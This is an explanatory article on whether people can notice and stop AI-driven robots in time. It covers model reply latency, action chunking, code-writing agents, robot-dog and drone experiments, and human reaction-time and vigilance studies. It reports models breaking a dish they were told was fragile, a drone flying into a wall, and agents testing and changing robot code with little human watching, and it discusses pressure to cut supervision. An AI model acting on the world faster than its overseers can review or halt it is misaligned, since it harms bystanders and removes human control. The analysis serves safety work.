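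OpenAI's later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, led a benchmark that used a simulated humanoid in November 2026. The models in that test wrote programs instead of choosing each movement, so the results are weak evidence of how well they can control a robot directly.

### One reply can start a long movement

In RoboDojo's official set-up, the arm finishes its planned path before Astra receives another image. Wang and colleagues noticed that the planning software occasionally produced an unstable path. One such path carried the arm across the table and in front of the camera before Astra received another image. Astra's command specified an ordinary target position, so someone who read only the command would have had no warning.

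They then stopped each movement after 20 steps, or about 0.8 seconds, discarded the rest and gave Astra new images. On a reduced set of 111 episodes, the average score rose from 34.7 to 38.0 out of 100, and the score for precision tasks rose from 9.4 to 25.0. Further changes, mainly depth estimates and code for calculating positions from the images, raised the average to 50.3, compared with 29.7 for the official set-up. This suggests that much of Astra's apparent clumsiness came from the software around it.

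The time limit can help bystanders too, because they have several seconds to press the stop button after each short movement. But it can't protect anything the arm reaches within the 0.8 seconds, which at 1 m/s is anything within 80 cm.

Another way to reduce the pauses is to let a robot policy do part of the work. The Galbot Team (2026), in *Systematically Exploring the Capabilities of GPT-6 Astra as Embodied Policies*, combined Astra with π0.5, a VLA from the robotics company Physical Intelligence. Astra corrected the target where necessary and moved the gripper into a good starting position for the policy. The pair succeeded in 48% of trials on a selection of RoboDojo tasks. Over 50 trials, the pair used 625 million tokens (the units of text and image that a language model processes), a little over half of the 1.13 billion used for direct control. The team still lists Astra's latency as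 a practical limit.

### How robot policies avoid the pauses

Robot policies respond much faster, though the first VLAs were also slow. The largest version of Google's RT-2, from 2023, produced one to three commands a second. Understanding Robots notes that Physical Intelligence's first VLA, π0, needs 73 milliseconds to compute one second of movement. π0 has 3.3 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a neural network, while outside estimates put Astra's count in the trillions.

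The policies also gain time by computing movements in batches, called action chunks. A policy might compute the next 50 small movements from one set of camera images, and the robot carries out the first 25. In the simplest arrangement, the arm then stops briefly while the robot takes new images and computes another chunk.

To avoid stalling, the software can compute the next chunk while the arm is still carrying out the current one. But the arm keeps moving during the computation, so the new chunk starts from a position the arm has already left, and the motion can become jerky or inaccurate. *VLASH* (Tang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) presents a method that corrects for this. The software adds up the movements the arm is already set to make during the computation and gives the policy the position the arm will be in when the new chunk begins. In a set of fast simulated tasks with a delay of four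 steps, the correction raised the success rate from 51.2% to 81.7%. The method can't correct for the movements of a person reaching into the scene, because the software doesn't have those in advance.

### Control rate, reaction delay and task speed

People use "fast" for three different properties of a robot policy. The policy's control rate is the number of commands it sends per second. Its reaction delay is the time between a change in the scene and the robot's first movement in response. Task speed is how quickly the robot finishes the task.

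Tang and colleagues calculate the longest possible reaction delay. If *L* is the time needed to compute a chunk and *D* the time needed to carry it out, the delay is

$$T_{\text{stop and compute}} = D + 2L \qquad\qquad T_{\text{compute while moving}} = 2L$$

A robot takes longest to respond to a hand that enters the scene just after the camera has taken its image. A robot that stops to compute must finish the current computation, carry out the whole chunk of movements and then compute again before it can respond. A robot that computes continuously can include the hand in its next computation, so it waits only for the current computation and the next one.

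For π0.5 on a powerful H100 chip, *D* is 500 milliseconds and *L* is about 23. The longest delay is therefore 546 milliseconds if the robot stops to compute and 46 if it doesn't. The control rate is 50 Hz in both cases, so it can't be used to tell them apart. At table tennis, the robot returned 11 of 20 serves with VLASH and none when it stopped to compute. A version that computed while moving but lacked the position correction also missed all 20, so a short delay wasn't enough without accurate movement.

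A robot can finish a task faster without receiving commands more often. Tang and colleagues merged neighbouring small movements into larger ones, so that each command moved the arm further. The robot then picked, placed and sorted objects up to twice as fast, while remaining at least as accurate as the version that stops to compute, running at normal speed. For stacking cubes, which takes more precision, the equivalent speedup was 1.5 times.

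Physical Intelligence's newer model, π0.7, accepts written requests for speed. Ai, Amin and colleagues (2026), in *π0.7*, trained it on recordings labelled with the time each task took and a quality score. When they run the model, they request top quality and a completion time faster than about 85% of the recorded examples. Most of their robots run at 50 Hz, and a pair of heavier UR5e arms runs at 20 Hz. The model computes 50 movements at once, and the robot carries out 15 or 25 of them before switching to the next set, so a 50 Hz robot uses new observations every 0.3 to 0.5 seconds. Training also prepared the model for computing delays of up to 240 milliseconds. These settings imply a longest reaction delay of about 0.74 seconds at 50 Hz, a figure calculated from the design rather than measured.

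The same reasoning gives a very different figure for Astra, which takes 18.56 seconds per reply. If a hand entered the scene just after the camera took an image, the arm could make one movement chosen without accounting for the hand before Astra chose one that did. The two replies would take about 37 seconds, plus the time for the first movement.

| System | Commands | One computation | Longest reaction delay |
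|---|---|---|---|
| Astra, direct control | One target per reply | 18.56 s on average | About 37 s plus one movement (calculated) |
| π0.7 | 50 Hz on most robots | Up to 240 ms (design limit) | About 0.74 s (calculated) |
| π0.5, stopping to compute | 50 Hz | 23 ms | 546 ms |
| π0.5 with VLASH | 50 Hz | 23 ms | 46 ms |

A 50 Hz robot carries out 100 commands in the 2 seconds that the alert bystander needed in the earlier example. π0.7 would replace its plan four to six times in that time, so a person would be too slow to approve either single commands or whole chunks of them.

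A short reaction delay is mostly good for people nearby. A robot that can respond to a hand within 50 milliseconds could turn away long before anyone reached the stop button, if it has learned in training to avoid hands. None of these tests measured whether the robots avoid hands. Higher task speed, by contrast, makes supervision harder because it gives people less time to intervene.

### Speed against reliability

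These success rates may seem surprisingly low to people who have watched robot videos. Newman (2026), in *14 Reasons Robotics is Hard*, argues that such videos are a poor measure of progress. The one successful attempt may have followed 99 failures, the company may have arranged the scene to avoid whatever the robot can't do, and editing can make a robot look faster and more reliable than it is. Toloka plays some of its clips of successful attempts at five times their real speed. The clips are labeled, but a viewer who missed the label would greatly underestimate how much time a bystander has to react. Newman puts more trust in public competitions, where it is harder to show only the good attempts.

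Success rates are lower in benchmarks that count every attempt. *RoboLab* (Yang, Dagli and colleagues, 2026) tested five robot policies on 120 pick-and-place tasks in a realistic simulation, with ten attempts at each. The best policy, π0.5, succeeded in 28.0% of attempts overall and 13.5% on complex tasks. Its overall success rate fell to 15.3% when the instructions were vague. On two simple tasks, changing the lighting made little difference, but moving the camera on the robot's wrist cut π0.5's success rate to 60%. The simulation leaves out soft objects such as cloth, but it ranked the four policies that also had real-world scores in the same order as the real-world tests.

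Nvidia tested Astra on the same 120 tasks. Astra succeeded 66.3% of the time under direct control and 74.8% when it worked in one continuous session with OpenAI's Codex software, unwire.hk reports. The best specialized model on the leaderboard reached 51.0%. Astra, a general-purpose model, was therefore more reliable on this benchmark, but it was also slower. On two simple tasks, π0.5's successful attempts averaged between 9 and 22 seconds, depending on the conditions, which is about as long as a single reply from Astra takes.

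Moving slowly doesn't make a robot more reliable, though. Among the five policies in Yang and colleagues' tests, the faster a policy moved the gripper, the more often it succeeded. The fast policies also did better than Astra on RoboDojo's precision tasks. Astra, the general-purpose model, seems to do better mainly where the robot has to understand what someone is asking for.

A supervisor's workload depends on both the robot's speed and its reliability. A robot that attempts a task every 20 seconds and succeeds 28% of the time fails about twice a minute. If Astra needed ten replies for each attempt and succeeded 66.3% of the time, it would fail about once every nine minutes. Most of these failures would be harmless, such as a gripper closing on nothing, but a supervisor would have to look at each one to know.

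Counting failed tasks also misses some errors. In one of Yang and colleagues' examples, the robot dropped a milk jug short of the bin, then picked up an orange by mistake and put that in the bin. It still finished the task, and the benchmark recorded a success.

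## Tests of AI models that write the robot's program

Once a model's program is running, the model's reply time no longer slows the robot unless something happens that the code can't handle and the program calls the model for a new decision.

Suppose a task takes *n* movements of *m* seconds each, and the model needs *L* seconds per reply. The total times are

$$T_{\text{direct}} = n(L + m) \qquad\qquad T_{\text{program}} = W + nm + kL$$

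*W* is the time the model takes to write the program, and *k* is the number of times the program stops to call the model. *W* is zero when someone runs the same program again.

The table below shows this for an invented task of 20 one-second movements, assuming each reply takes 10 seconds and writing the program takes a minute.

| How the arm is controlled | Total time | Share of time the arm moves | Longest movement without a pause |
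|---|---|---|---|
| Direct control | 220 s | 9% | 1 s |
| Program, first run | 80 s | 25% | 20 s |
| Program, later run | 20 s | 100% | 20 s |
| Later run, one call to the model halfway | 30 s | 67% | 10 s |

The arm moves at the same speed in every row, but a bystander gets 10 seconds to think after each movement under direct control and no time on a later run of the program.

When something unexpected happens, the robot's program may run code written for that situation, or it may stop and call the AI model. It may also fail to detect the event and carry on without losing any time, so a quick, smooth run is poor evidence that nothing has gone wrong.

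### Taking the model out of the loop

Many systems that write robot code still call the model often. The Decoder's *AI models fail at robot control without human designed building blocks* describes CaP-X, a project in which general-purpose models wrote control code for seven manipulation tasks, starting with lifting a cube. The project used software engineering techniques such as automated debugging and a growing library of reusable functions.

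Correcting code while the robot works takes time. According to *Robotics Harness Optimization*, an earlier system, CaP-Agent0, made up to 66 model calls in a single attempt. At 5 seconds per call, that would add five and a half minutes of waiting. Without these calls, CaP-Agent0's success rate fell from 68.29% to 24%.

In *Robotics Harness Optimization*, a model improves the code during training, and the robot then runs a frozen version that no model edits. The frozen code succeeded 70.0% of the time, about as often as CaP-Agent0 did with its corrections. Bystanders no longer get the pauses between corrections, but reviewers can inspect a finished, readable program for as long as they like before the robot moves.

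A program can also cover situations the model never saw. Merler, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents for Generalized Task and Motion Planning Problems*, had coding agents (language models that write and run software) produce one program for each of 28 simulated environments. The same program has to work when the number, shape and arrangement of the objects change, so the model doesn't have to reply again for each new layout. However, the simulator gives the program the exact state of every object, while a real robot has to estimate it from its sensors and can get it wrong.

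In Understanding Robots' *OpenAI's Astra model is shockingly good at robotics*, the Princeton researcher Zeyu Shen points out that Astra is far too large to run on a robot, so robots would probably need a small local model in case the internet connection fails. A program stored on the robot can also keep it running without a connection. But this means that cutting the model's connection in an emergency may not stop the robot, unless the program checks the connection and halts when it is lost.

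### A robot dog heads for the wrong table

Anthropic's *Project Fetch* (2025) describes a case in which someone had to interrupt a short program. In August 2025, Anthropic divided eight of its researchers and engineers, none with much robotics experience, into two teams of four and asked each team to make a robot dog fetch a beach ball. Only one team could use Claude. The teams first used the manufacturer's controller, then wrote their own software to drive the dog, and finally tried to make it find and fetch the ball by itself.

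By the morning, the team with Claude was driving its robot dog with a program that Claude had largely written, while the other team was still sitting at a table, trying to connect to its own dog. The first team told its dog to walk forward at 1 metre per second for 5 seconds, overlooking that the other team's table was less than 5 metres away. The dog headed for the table, but the organiser grabbed it and switched it off before it damaged anything or hurt anyone.

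The organiser had less than 5 seconds from the dog's first step, about as long as the alert bystander had in the earlier worked example. The program would have ended 15 seconds before the remote operator in that example understood the scene. Anthropic didn't measure the organiser's reaction time, so the incident can't confirm the 2-second reaction time assumed for the bystander. But it shows that a person in the room can sometimes stop a robot moving at walking pace.

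The organiser could grab the robot dog because it was within reach and small enough to hold. A person couldn't have grabbed a heavy industrial arm in the same way. The people at the table were looking at their screens and noticed the robot as the sound of its feet grew louder, so a quieter machine would have given them less warning.

The mistake was human, and approving the command first would probably not have prevented it, because the people approving it would have been the same ones who got the distance wrong. Someone from the other team might have caught it, but only by checking the command against the position of the table, since the command itself contained nothing unusual.

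### What the two teams understood about their robots

Over the day, the team with Claude completed seven of eight tasks and the other team completed six. On the tasks both teams completed, the team with Claude took about half as long. That team's biggest advantage was in connecting to the robot and its sensors. The other team rejected the easiest connection method after reading incorrect information online, and the organisers eventually gave that team a hint.

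The team with Claude also wrote about nine times as much code. Members of both teams guessed that the team without Claude would do better in a quiz on the robot's software library. Nobody gave the quiz, so this is only an impression, but it matters for monitoring because people who understand less of a program are likely to take longer to work out why the robot is misbehaving, even if they see the problem immediately.

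On the other hand, the program written with Claude's help made the robot dog easier to watch because it gave the operator live video from its point of view. The other team steered using still images that arrived at intervals, so its operator couldn't see what had happened since the last one. AI-written software can therefore help people notice a problem sooner while making its cause harder to find.

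The ball detector showed how a program can fail outside the conditions its makers tested. Claude's team had a green ball and trained its detector to recognise green balls. The detector worked in testing but had trouble when the ball lay on the green artificial grass that marked the starting point. The dog only failed to find the ball, but an equally narrow detector for people or obstacles could let a robot walk into them at full speed, without a pause that would warn anyone.

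### From three hours of engineering to ten minutes

*Project Fetch: Phase two* (Ilie, Freeman and Troy, June 2026) reports three trials in which Claude Opus 4.7, connected to the robot dog through a laptop, attempted the programming tasks without a human team. Opus 4.7 took an average of 9 minutes 35 seconds to complete the four tasks that both original teams had finished. The team with Claude had taken 181 minutes, and the team without it 361 minutes.

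The comparison included a fifth task, which only the team with Claude had finished. That team took 264 minutes to complete all five tasks, while Opus 4.7 took 12 minutes 7 seconds. Claude Opus 4.1, the model the team had used ten months earlier, couldn't do the tasks by itself.

These times measure how long the engineering took, such as connecting to the camera and writing a program to detect the ball. They don't measure how fast the robot dog moved or whether someone could have stopped it, and the time spent writing a program doesn't determine how fast the robot moves. The times also compare a model with beginners. A professional who knew this robot would presumably have been much faster than either team.

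Opus 4.7 did less well once the dog had to touch the ball. It could position the dog behind the ball and knock it towards the starting point, but it couldn't control the ball well enough to bring it back. With practice, the human volunteers had done this using a hand-held controller, watching where the ball went after each nudge and correcting the next one. Nobody on the original teams wrote a program that could do the same, although a researcher with more robotics experience later succeeded.

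In these trials, a researcher still plugged in the laptop, entered the first prompt, approved commands and gave permission to move on to each new task. The 9 minutes 35 seconds presumably includes the time these steps took. If so, approval need not slow a project much.

It is less clear how much the approvals could have prevented. Opus 4.7 wrote 1,045 lines of code. If all of them were for the five tasks, a person would have had to read about 86 lines a minute to keep up. Ilie and colleagues don't report how closely the researcher checked the commands or whether he or she began approving them out of habit.

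The faster engineering does give an organisation less time to notice that somebody is connecting an AI model to a machine. When the work took several people half a day, a manager or safety officer could easily have come across it before the robot moved, but a ten-minute job can be finished before anyone else knows about it.

### A drone that follows a person

Anthropic and Andon Labs' *Project Pilot*, published in July 2026, tested whether models could write software that lets a small drone find and follow a particular person in an office. Search and rescue teams could use this ability, but so could people carrying out unlawful surveillance.

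Andon Labs, a company that tests AI models, divided the task into five parts and reproduced each one in simulation. The benchmark, Drone-Bench, covers mapping the office, locating the drone on the map, flying between rooms, recognising the person and following them. The company's staff, who were AI experts but not full-time roboticists, worked with coding agents to produce a reference solution for each part. A model passed if its program did at least as well as the reference solution.

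Andon Labs tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, ranging from GPT-4o to GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5. Newer models generally got further. Fable 5 did best. In at least one of its ten simulated runs, it matched the reference on every part except mapping, where the best result was about 47% of the reference. Its average over the ten runs matched the reference on only three parts. The models' average results trailed their best results by about six months.

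On the real drone, Fable 5's program followed a person more closely than the reference program did. A program can follow a person because it adjusts the drone's movement using new camera images, without waiting for the model. If Astra were steering directly, the person could leave the room before the drone responded.

But Fable 5 couldn't get the drone from one room to another. Errors in its map caused errors in the drone's estimated position and route, and it flew the drone into a wall it had mistaken for a doorway. Someone watching would have seen the drone move steadily towards a fixed point, much as it would towards a real doorway. To recognise the mistake early, they would have needed to know where the drone was supposed to go and to see that there was no opening there.

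The test drones flew slowly in a single office with few people. Anthropic and Andon Labs don't report the drones' speed or how long a person needed to take over, so the project measures what the programs could do but gives no direct evidence on whether a supervisor could have prevented the collision.

People chose the task, divided it up, built the simulations and wrote the reference solution with AI help. The models also did some of their own testing. In one run, Fable 5 built a rough simulation of its test environment and used it to fix mistakes before submitting its program. Testing this way should leave fewer surprises that need a new decision during the flight, but much of the trial and error then happens without anyone watching.

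Anthropic and Andon Labs expect pressure to reduce human oversight as the models become more reliable. When AI coding tools were new, people approved nearly every action, but within months they were letting models work through long tasks with little intervention. The same could happen with drones once a model consistently matches the reference, because a company might then see a human supervisor mainly as an expense. This prediction relies on an analogy with coding, and drone operators have good reason to give up approvals more slowly, because a drone's mistakes are harder to undo than a bad code edit.

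### A humanoid that moves for a small part of the time

In October 2026, the testing company Artificial Analysis previewed a benchmark in which models control physical robot arms. Its *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) describes a second benchmark, released on 25 November, in which nine models each controlled a simulated Unitree G1 humanoid in ten household and light industrial tasks. For each task, a model had five practice attempts and could keep only the files it had written, including notes and code. It then attempted the task in ten new scenes with different rooms, lighting and layouts.

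GPT-6.2 Astra scored highest, with 71.0 out of 100, including partial credit. It fully succeeded in 61 of its 100 attempts, compared with 43 for Claude Fable 5.2 and 41 for GPT-6.2 Sol. The original GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI had released less than three months earlier, scored 46.1.

Success rates varied widely between tasks. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded every time at playing a toy piano, adding on an abacus and fitting a part onto a cart that arrived by conveyor. All nine models also walked the robot to its goal without disturbing any packages. Those four tasks account for 40 of Astra's 61 successes, so it succeeded in only 21 of 60 attempts at the other six. Across 90 attempts, the nine models put only five dishes in the dishwasher rack, and none of them got any laundry into the washing machine.

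The walking results depended on how the models were connected to the robot. Laurente-Ticong notes that a separate controller kept the humanoid balanced, so the models never had to send balance corrections.

Laurente-Ticong reports that the simulated robot spent only a small fraction of each session moving. She gives no percentage, but her finding shows that writing code doesn't remove every pause. The models probably wrote a short program, looked at the result and wrote another, which would mean a large *k* in the formula above. A supervisor watching a robot that stood still most of the time and moved in bursts could easily underestimate how fast it moved during those bursts.

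Those bursts could do damage. In another experiment, Artificial Analysis gave the robot a dish and told the models that it was fragile. Seven of the nine models, including GPT-6.2 Astra, broke it at least once. The pauses would have given a supervisor time to stop the next movement, but only after the dish had broken.

Simulations may also make the robots look more capable than they are. Robocurve warns in its Y Combinator company profile that models can do well in simulation and much worse in the real world. The company sells tests on physical robots, so it has a commercial interest in this claim.

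Longer jobs were harder even in simulation. *AI vẫn bất lực khi điều khiển robot làm trọn vẹn* (2026), an article on the Vietnamese news site Kiến Thức, reports on Robots' Last Exam, a test published on 28 November with complete workflows such as preparing a drink in a café. When nine models had to control a simulated two-armed robot, none completed any of the 16 workflows. Fable 5.2 completed five of them when it could use free-floating grippers and a movable camera instead of a robot's body. It also completed 46 of 80 short tasks that began from a prepared scene.

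These failures mean that a general-purpose model working through a whole job would still need frequent help. We can learn little from them about whether people could stop it in time, because a robot that fails to make coffee can still knock over the kettle in half a second.

### The same model with faster controls

A robot can become much faster without a better model. In Robocurve's bottle test, tools for changing the arms' speed and sending several commands at once cut Astra's median time by about three-quarters. According to Laurente-Ticong, both versions had the same allowance of model calls, so the speed gain didn't come from consulting the model more often.

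The test included only ten attempts for each set of controls. A difference in successes at least as large as the one Robocurve found would arise by chance about 3% of the time. The medians are less certain, since the slower one may be based on only five successful attempts. Laurente-Ticong doesn't separate the time saved by moving faster from the time saved by waiting less.

If the arms move at the same speed and wait less, a supervisor has just as long to react to each movement but less time to think between movements. If the arms also move faster, the supervisor has less time for both. When the arms receive several commands at once, someone who spots a mistake in the second of five has to cancel the remaining three as well, so a stop button that interrupts only the current movement would not be enough.

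Robocurve developed the new controls with Codex, OpenAI's coding software, so an AI system helped write the controls that made another AI system's robot faster. The new controls also made each attempt much cheaper, which gives companies a strong financial reason to make similar changes. Laurente-Ticong recommends that companies try different controls before paying for a more advanced model, and that they leave the machine's safety limits unchanged.

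Limits on speed and force would still protect people after such an update, but an estimate of how many robots one person can supervise might no longer hold. If a company tested its staffing with the slow controls and then installed the fast ones, each robot could complete about four times as many tasks in an hour. Even if failures per task fell by half, the supervisor would face twice as many failures per hour. A company that repeats its safety tests only when it changes the model would miss this increase.

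### Robots that keep working between decisions

In other systems, the language model plans only the larger steps and leaves the action to the robot. Google researchers explored this approach in April 2022 with SayCan, which used a language model to break a request such as cleaning up a spill into a list of steps, according to Understanding Robots.

A recent version combines Astra with π0.5 and a third, smaller model. Le Fil Robotique's *Astra peut-il résoudre RoboMME sans exploser le budget ?* (2026), a machine-written summary of the research, reports the system's results on RoboMME, a benchmark of tasks that require memory. Astra chooses the next goal, such as retrieving an object that is now hidden, and π0.5 uses new camera images to move the arm towards that goal. After each batch of movements, the third model checks whether the robot has reached the goal. The system calls Astra again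 only when the goal is complete or a particular event occurs.

The combination succeeded in 79.13% of episodes and averaged 3.63 calls to Astra per episode. A person who read every reply from Astra would see fewer than four decisions per episode on average, while the robot policy chose all the movements in between. The small model monitors the robot continually, but it checks whether a step is finished, not whether it is safe.

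Coding agents can also run the experiments that improve a robot's behaviour. The Decoder's *Nvidia research shows robots that train themselves through AI coding agents* describes ENPIRE, a project by Nvidia, Carnegie Mellon University and UC Berkeley that gives each of eight real two-armed robot stations its own coding agent. People give some feedback while the agent sets safety boundaries and writes software to reset the workspace and judge each attempt. The agent then works alone, changing the training code, running the robot and using the results to choose its next change.

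The robots reached success rates of up to 99% on the hardest tasks, which included sorting pins into a box and cutting a cable tie. One of the agents' automatic checks, for a cable-tie task, responded in under 150 milliseconds, and a person would be far too slow to do the same job. People could still check whether the software was judging attempts correctly, but only afterwards, from recordings.

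The eight agents shared their code, so an improvement at one station could spread to the others. A mistake could presumably spread the same way, although the agents test code on their own robots and discard ideas that don't work. Together, the agents learned to push a T-shaped block into position in about two hours, compared with five for a single agent. All three types of coding agent that the researchers tried solved the block-pushing task in simulation, but two failed on the real robots.

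The researchers also propose measuring the share of research time each robot spends working. A higher share is better for a laboratory that has paid for eight stations, but it leaves a technician less time to check what a robot has just done before it starts again.

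## Experiments on how quickly people notice and intervene

The earlier worked examples assumed that an alert bystander would take 2 seconds to get a stop signal to a machine and that a remote operator would take 20. Psychologists and traffic engineers have timed many of the steps involved, mostly in car drivers, and their results range from about 0.2 seconds to more than 20 seconds. The time depends mostly on what the person was doing beforehand and how much they have to work out before acting.

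### Expected signals and unexpected obstacles

People respond fastest when they know what is coming and have only one thing to do about it. In *Factors influencing the latency of simple reaction time* (Woods, Wyma and colleagues, 2015), 1,469 adults in New Zealand pressed a mouse button whenever a bull's-eye appeared on a screen, every one to two seconds. The average response took 231 milliseconds, or 213 after subtracting the delays of the screen and the mouse. Detecting the target took about 131 milliseconds, and moving the finger took most of the rest. Each year of age added only about half a millisecond. People failed to respond in time to about 3% of the targets, even though the test lasted only four minutes.

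That would still be too slow for the robot arm in the earlier example, which moved at 1 m/s and had 30 cm to go. If a person pressed the stop button after 231 milliseconds, the arm would travel 23 cm before the stop signal and another 10 cm while braking.

Surprise adds considerably to these times. In four coordinated experiments described in *Driver Perception–Brake Response in Stopping Sight Distance Situations*, drivers took about 1.1 seconds on average to brake for an unexpected object. Corada's *Stopping Distance*, which summarises American road-design guidance, cites a study by Johansson and Rumar in which 321 drivers who expected to brake averaged 0.66 seconds. About a tenth of them took 1.5 seconds or more. Drivers who didn't expect to brake took about a second longer. The guidance therefore allows 2.5 seconds, which is meant to cover more than 90% of drivers.

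A driver who brakes for an obstacle is usually already looking at the road, has a foot near the pedal and has practised the response for years. A robot's supervisor may have none of these advantages.

### Taking over from an automated car

Drivers of automated cars may be reading or holding a phone when the car needs help. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies with 4,556 participants. Each study measured the time from an alert or the appearance of a hazard until the driver braked, steered or pressed a button. The average takeover time was 2.72 seconds. Averages for the 520 experimental conditions ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with a standard deviation of 1.45 seconds, which doesn't include the differences between drivers within each condition.

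The longest average came from an experiment that gave drivers a 60-second countdown, so they presumably saw no reason to hurry. In situations that Zhang and colleagues classed as highly urgent, the average was 2.25 seconds, compared with 3.95 seconds in the least urgent ones. Takeover time therefore depends partly on how soon people think they need to act. Holding a device added 1.33 seconds. Drivers took over 1.41 seconds sooner with an audible alert than with a purely visual one, although few studies compared the two.

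Designers who plan for the average driver will leave many people short of time. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2025), a review of 100 articles, reports that takeover times are usually skewed, with a minority of drivers taking much longer than the rest. In one experiment it lists, older drivers who were reading took 4.33 seconds on average, with a standard deviation of 1.84. If those times followed a log-normal distribution, a common shape for skewed data, one in twenty of these drivers would have needed more than about 7.8 seconds.

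People can take much longer when they are in no danger. Claims Journal (2017), an insurance trade publication, reports that drivers in an experiment by Eriksson and Stanton needed 1.9 to 25.7 seconds to take control under non-critical conditions.

Test drivers on California's roads, who were formally trained and whose job was to watch the car, did much better. In *Autonomous Vehicles*, Dixit, Chand and Nair (2016) calculated from company reports for 2014 and 2015 that the drivers took control 0.83 seconds after an alert on average. These times start at the alert, so they exclude the time a driver would have needed to notice a failure that the car hadn't detected. Some drivers were probably far slower than the average, because the standard deviation for Mercedes-Benz's 487 takeovers was 0.90 seconds, which is more than the mean.

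A takeover can also count as complete before the car is safe. Liang and colleagues stop timing at the driver's first conscious input, such as pressing the brake pedal more than 10% of the way. *How much time do drivers need to obtain situation awareness?* (Lu, Coster and de Winter, 2017) cites simulator research suggesting that drivers may need 20 to 40 seconds to stabilise the car fully. This extra time matters less for a robot that only has to stop than for one that a person has to steer to safety.

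### Understanding a scene through a screen

A remote operator may have to start without knowing what is around the machine. To find out how long people take to understand a traffic scene, Lu and colleagues showed 34 people animated clips of motorway traffic lasting between 1 and 20 seconds. After each clip, the participants placed the surrounding cars on a map and marked how fast each was going compared with their own car. They placed the cars more accurately as the clips grew longer, up to about 7 to 12 seconds, after which extra time helped little. Their judgements of speed were still improving at 20 seconds.

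A robot's supervisor needs to know both where people are and whether the robot is about to hit them. Someone who has watched a camera feed for 8 seconds may know that a technician is standing to the left of the robot, but not whether the two are about to collide.

Drivers also need time to anticipate hazards they can't yet see. *Minimum time to situation awareness in scenarios involving transfer of control* tested drivers who got control back 4, 6, 8 or 12 seconds before reaching a place where a hazard might be hidden. According to Lu and colleagues, these drivers needed at least 8 seconds to anticipate a hidden pedestrian as accurately as people who had been driving all along.

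| Task | Typical time | What the time covers |
|---|---|---|
| Pressing a button at an expected signal | 0.23 s | Signal to button press |
| Taking over a test car, after training | 0.83 s | Alert to manual control |
| Braking for an unexpected object | 1.1 s | Object's appearance to braking |
| Taking over a car in an experiment | 2.72 s | Alert or hazard to first input |
| Learning where the surrounding cars are | 7–12 s | Watching only |
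| Judging how fast they are moving | 20 s or more | Watching only |

The times in these rows can't be added together, because a takeover already includes some noticing and understanding, and people often act before they understand everything. Even so, given these times, the remote operator's 20 seconds seems reasonable for someone who starts with no awareness of the situation, while the bystander's 2 seconds seems reasonable only if the person is already watching and has the button within reach.

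Operators who aren't in the vehicle may have further disadvantages. *Updating our understanding of situation awareness in relation to remote operators* (Mutzenich, Durant and colleagues, 2021) argues that a remote operator's awareness differs significantly from a driver's, and that controls should be designed to give remote operators a sense of being in the vehicle. They may lack sound, for example. The people at the table in Anthropic's robot dog experiment noticed the dog by its footsteps, but Lu and colleagues deliberately removed useful sound from their clips.

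Some services avoid the time pressure by having the machine stop before a person has to act. Mutzenich and colleagues describe a driverless shuttle in Bryan, Texas, that stops by itself for a pedestrian or an object and waits for a remote operator to authorise a restart. An operator who takes 20 seconds to understand the scene delays the passengers by 20 seconds. This approach works only when the shuttle detects the obstacle.

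### Long watches

In nearly all of these experiments, something happened within minutes. A person supervising a reliable robot may watch for hours before anything goes wrong.

In the 1940s, the British psychologist Norman Mackworth ran the classic experiment on long watches while studying why radar operators missed targets. He asked people to watch for two hours as a pointer moved around a blank clock face, one small jump a second. Twelve times in each half-hour, the pointer made a double jump, and the watcher had to press a key. People missed about 15% of the double jumps in the first half-hour and more than a quarter in each half-hour after that. Psychologists call this decline the vigilance decrement.

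Later research suggests that attention lapses because watching is demanding, rather than because it is too easy. In a 2008 review, the psychologists Joel Warm, Raja Parasuraman and Gerald Matthews concluded that sustained watching is hard mental work and stressful. If they are right, telling a supervisor to try harder will not help for long, and breaks or shorter shifts are more promising.

Mackworth's percentages don't apply directly to robots. A double jump lasted only an instant, while a robot dog dragging a bin across an office stays visible, so a watcher who misses the start can still notice it later. But Mackworth's watchers knew exactly what to look for, and it happened 24 times an hour, whereas a robot's supervisor may wait all week for a fault unlike any they have seen.

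### Trusting a machine that usually works

People also stop watching when a system rarely fails. Researchers call this complacency, although looking elsewhere can be a sensible use of time. In a 1993 experiment by Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh, people flew a simulated aircraft by hand while an automated system monitored the engines. They caught far fewer of the system's failures when its reliability stayed constant than when it varied. They caught nearly all the failures when checking the system was their only task. A technician who only watches one robot may therefore catch many more failures than one who is also answering email.

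According to *Driver Visual Attention Before and After Take-Over Requests During Automated Driving*, drivers on public roads also looked at the road less when the car drove itself than when they drove with or without assistance. Many spent the time on a phone or tablet.

Trust may slow people's reactions even when watching is their job. Dixit and colleagues found that the California test drivers reacted more slowly as the cars covered more autonomous miles. The drivers also chose to take over more often in months when the cars handed back control more often per mile. Dixit and colleagues attribute both findings to trust, which is plausible, but difficult roads or poor software in a given month could also have increased both kinds of takeover.

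The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued in "Ironies of Automation" (1983) that engineers automate the parts of a job they know how to automate and leave the rest to the operator, who must also step in when the automation fails. The operator therefore gets the hardest situations, but has less practice for them because the machine now does the routine work. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, think the same is beginning to happen to people who oversee AI agents, partly because some of them may never learn to do the task themselves.

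How much this matters for a robot depends on what the person has to do. Pressing a stop button takes hardly any skill if the robot can stop safely and the person has recognised the problem. Lowering a load from a jammed gripper by remote control takes a lot of skill, and an operator whose robot jams twice a year gets almost no practice at it.

### Watching several machines

Companies are unlikely to pay one person to watch each machine. Mutzenich and colleagues note that having one remote operator per vehicle would be uneconomical. But the earlier experiments with drones and automated vehicles showed that machines spend more time waiting for help when they share a supervisor.

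Memory and attention also limit how much one person can follow, even on a single screen. Lu and colleagues cite research by Pylyshyn and Storm in which people could track up to five moving objects, and an experiment by Gugerty in which drivers remembered the positions of surrounding cars less well as the number of cars grew. Gugerty's participants remembered the most hazardous cars best, but this tendency would help people monitoring machines only once they recognised which machine was hazardous.

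A simple calculation shows what happens when the machines don't call for help. Suppose an operator looks at *N* screens in turn for *g* seconds each, and notices any problem as soon as they look at the right screen. The average delay before they do so is

$$\text{average delay} = \frac{(N-1)^2}{2N}\,g$$

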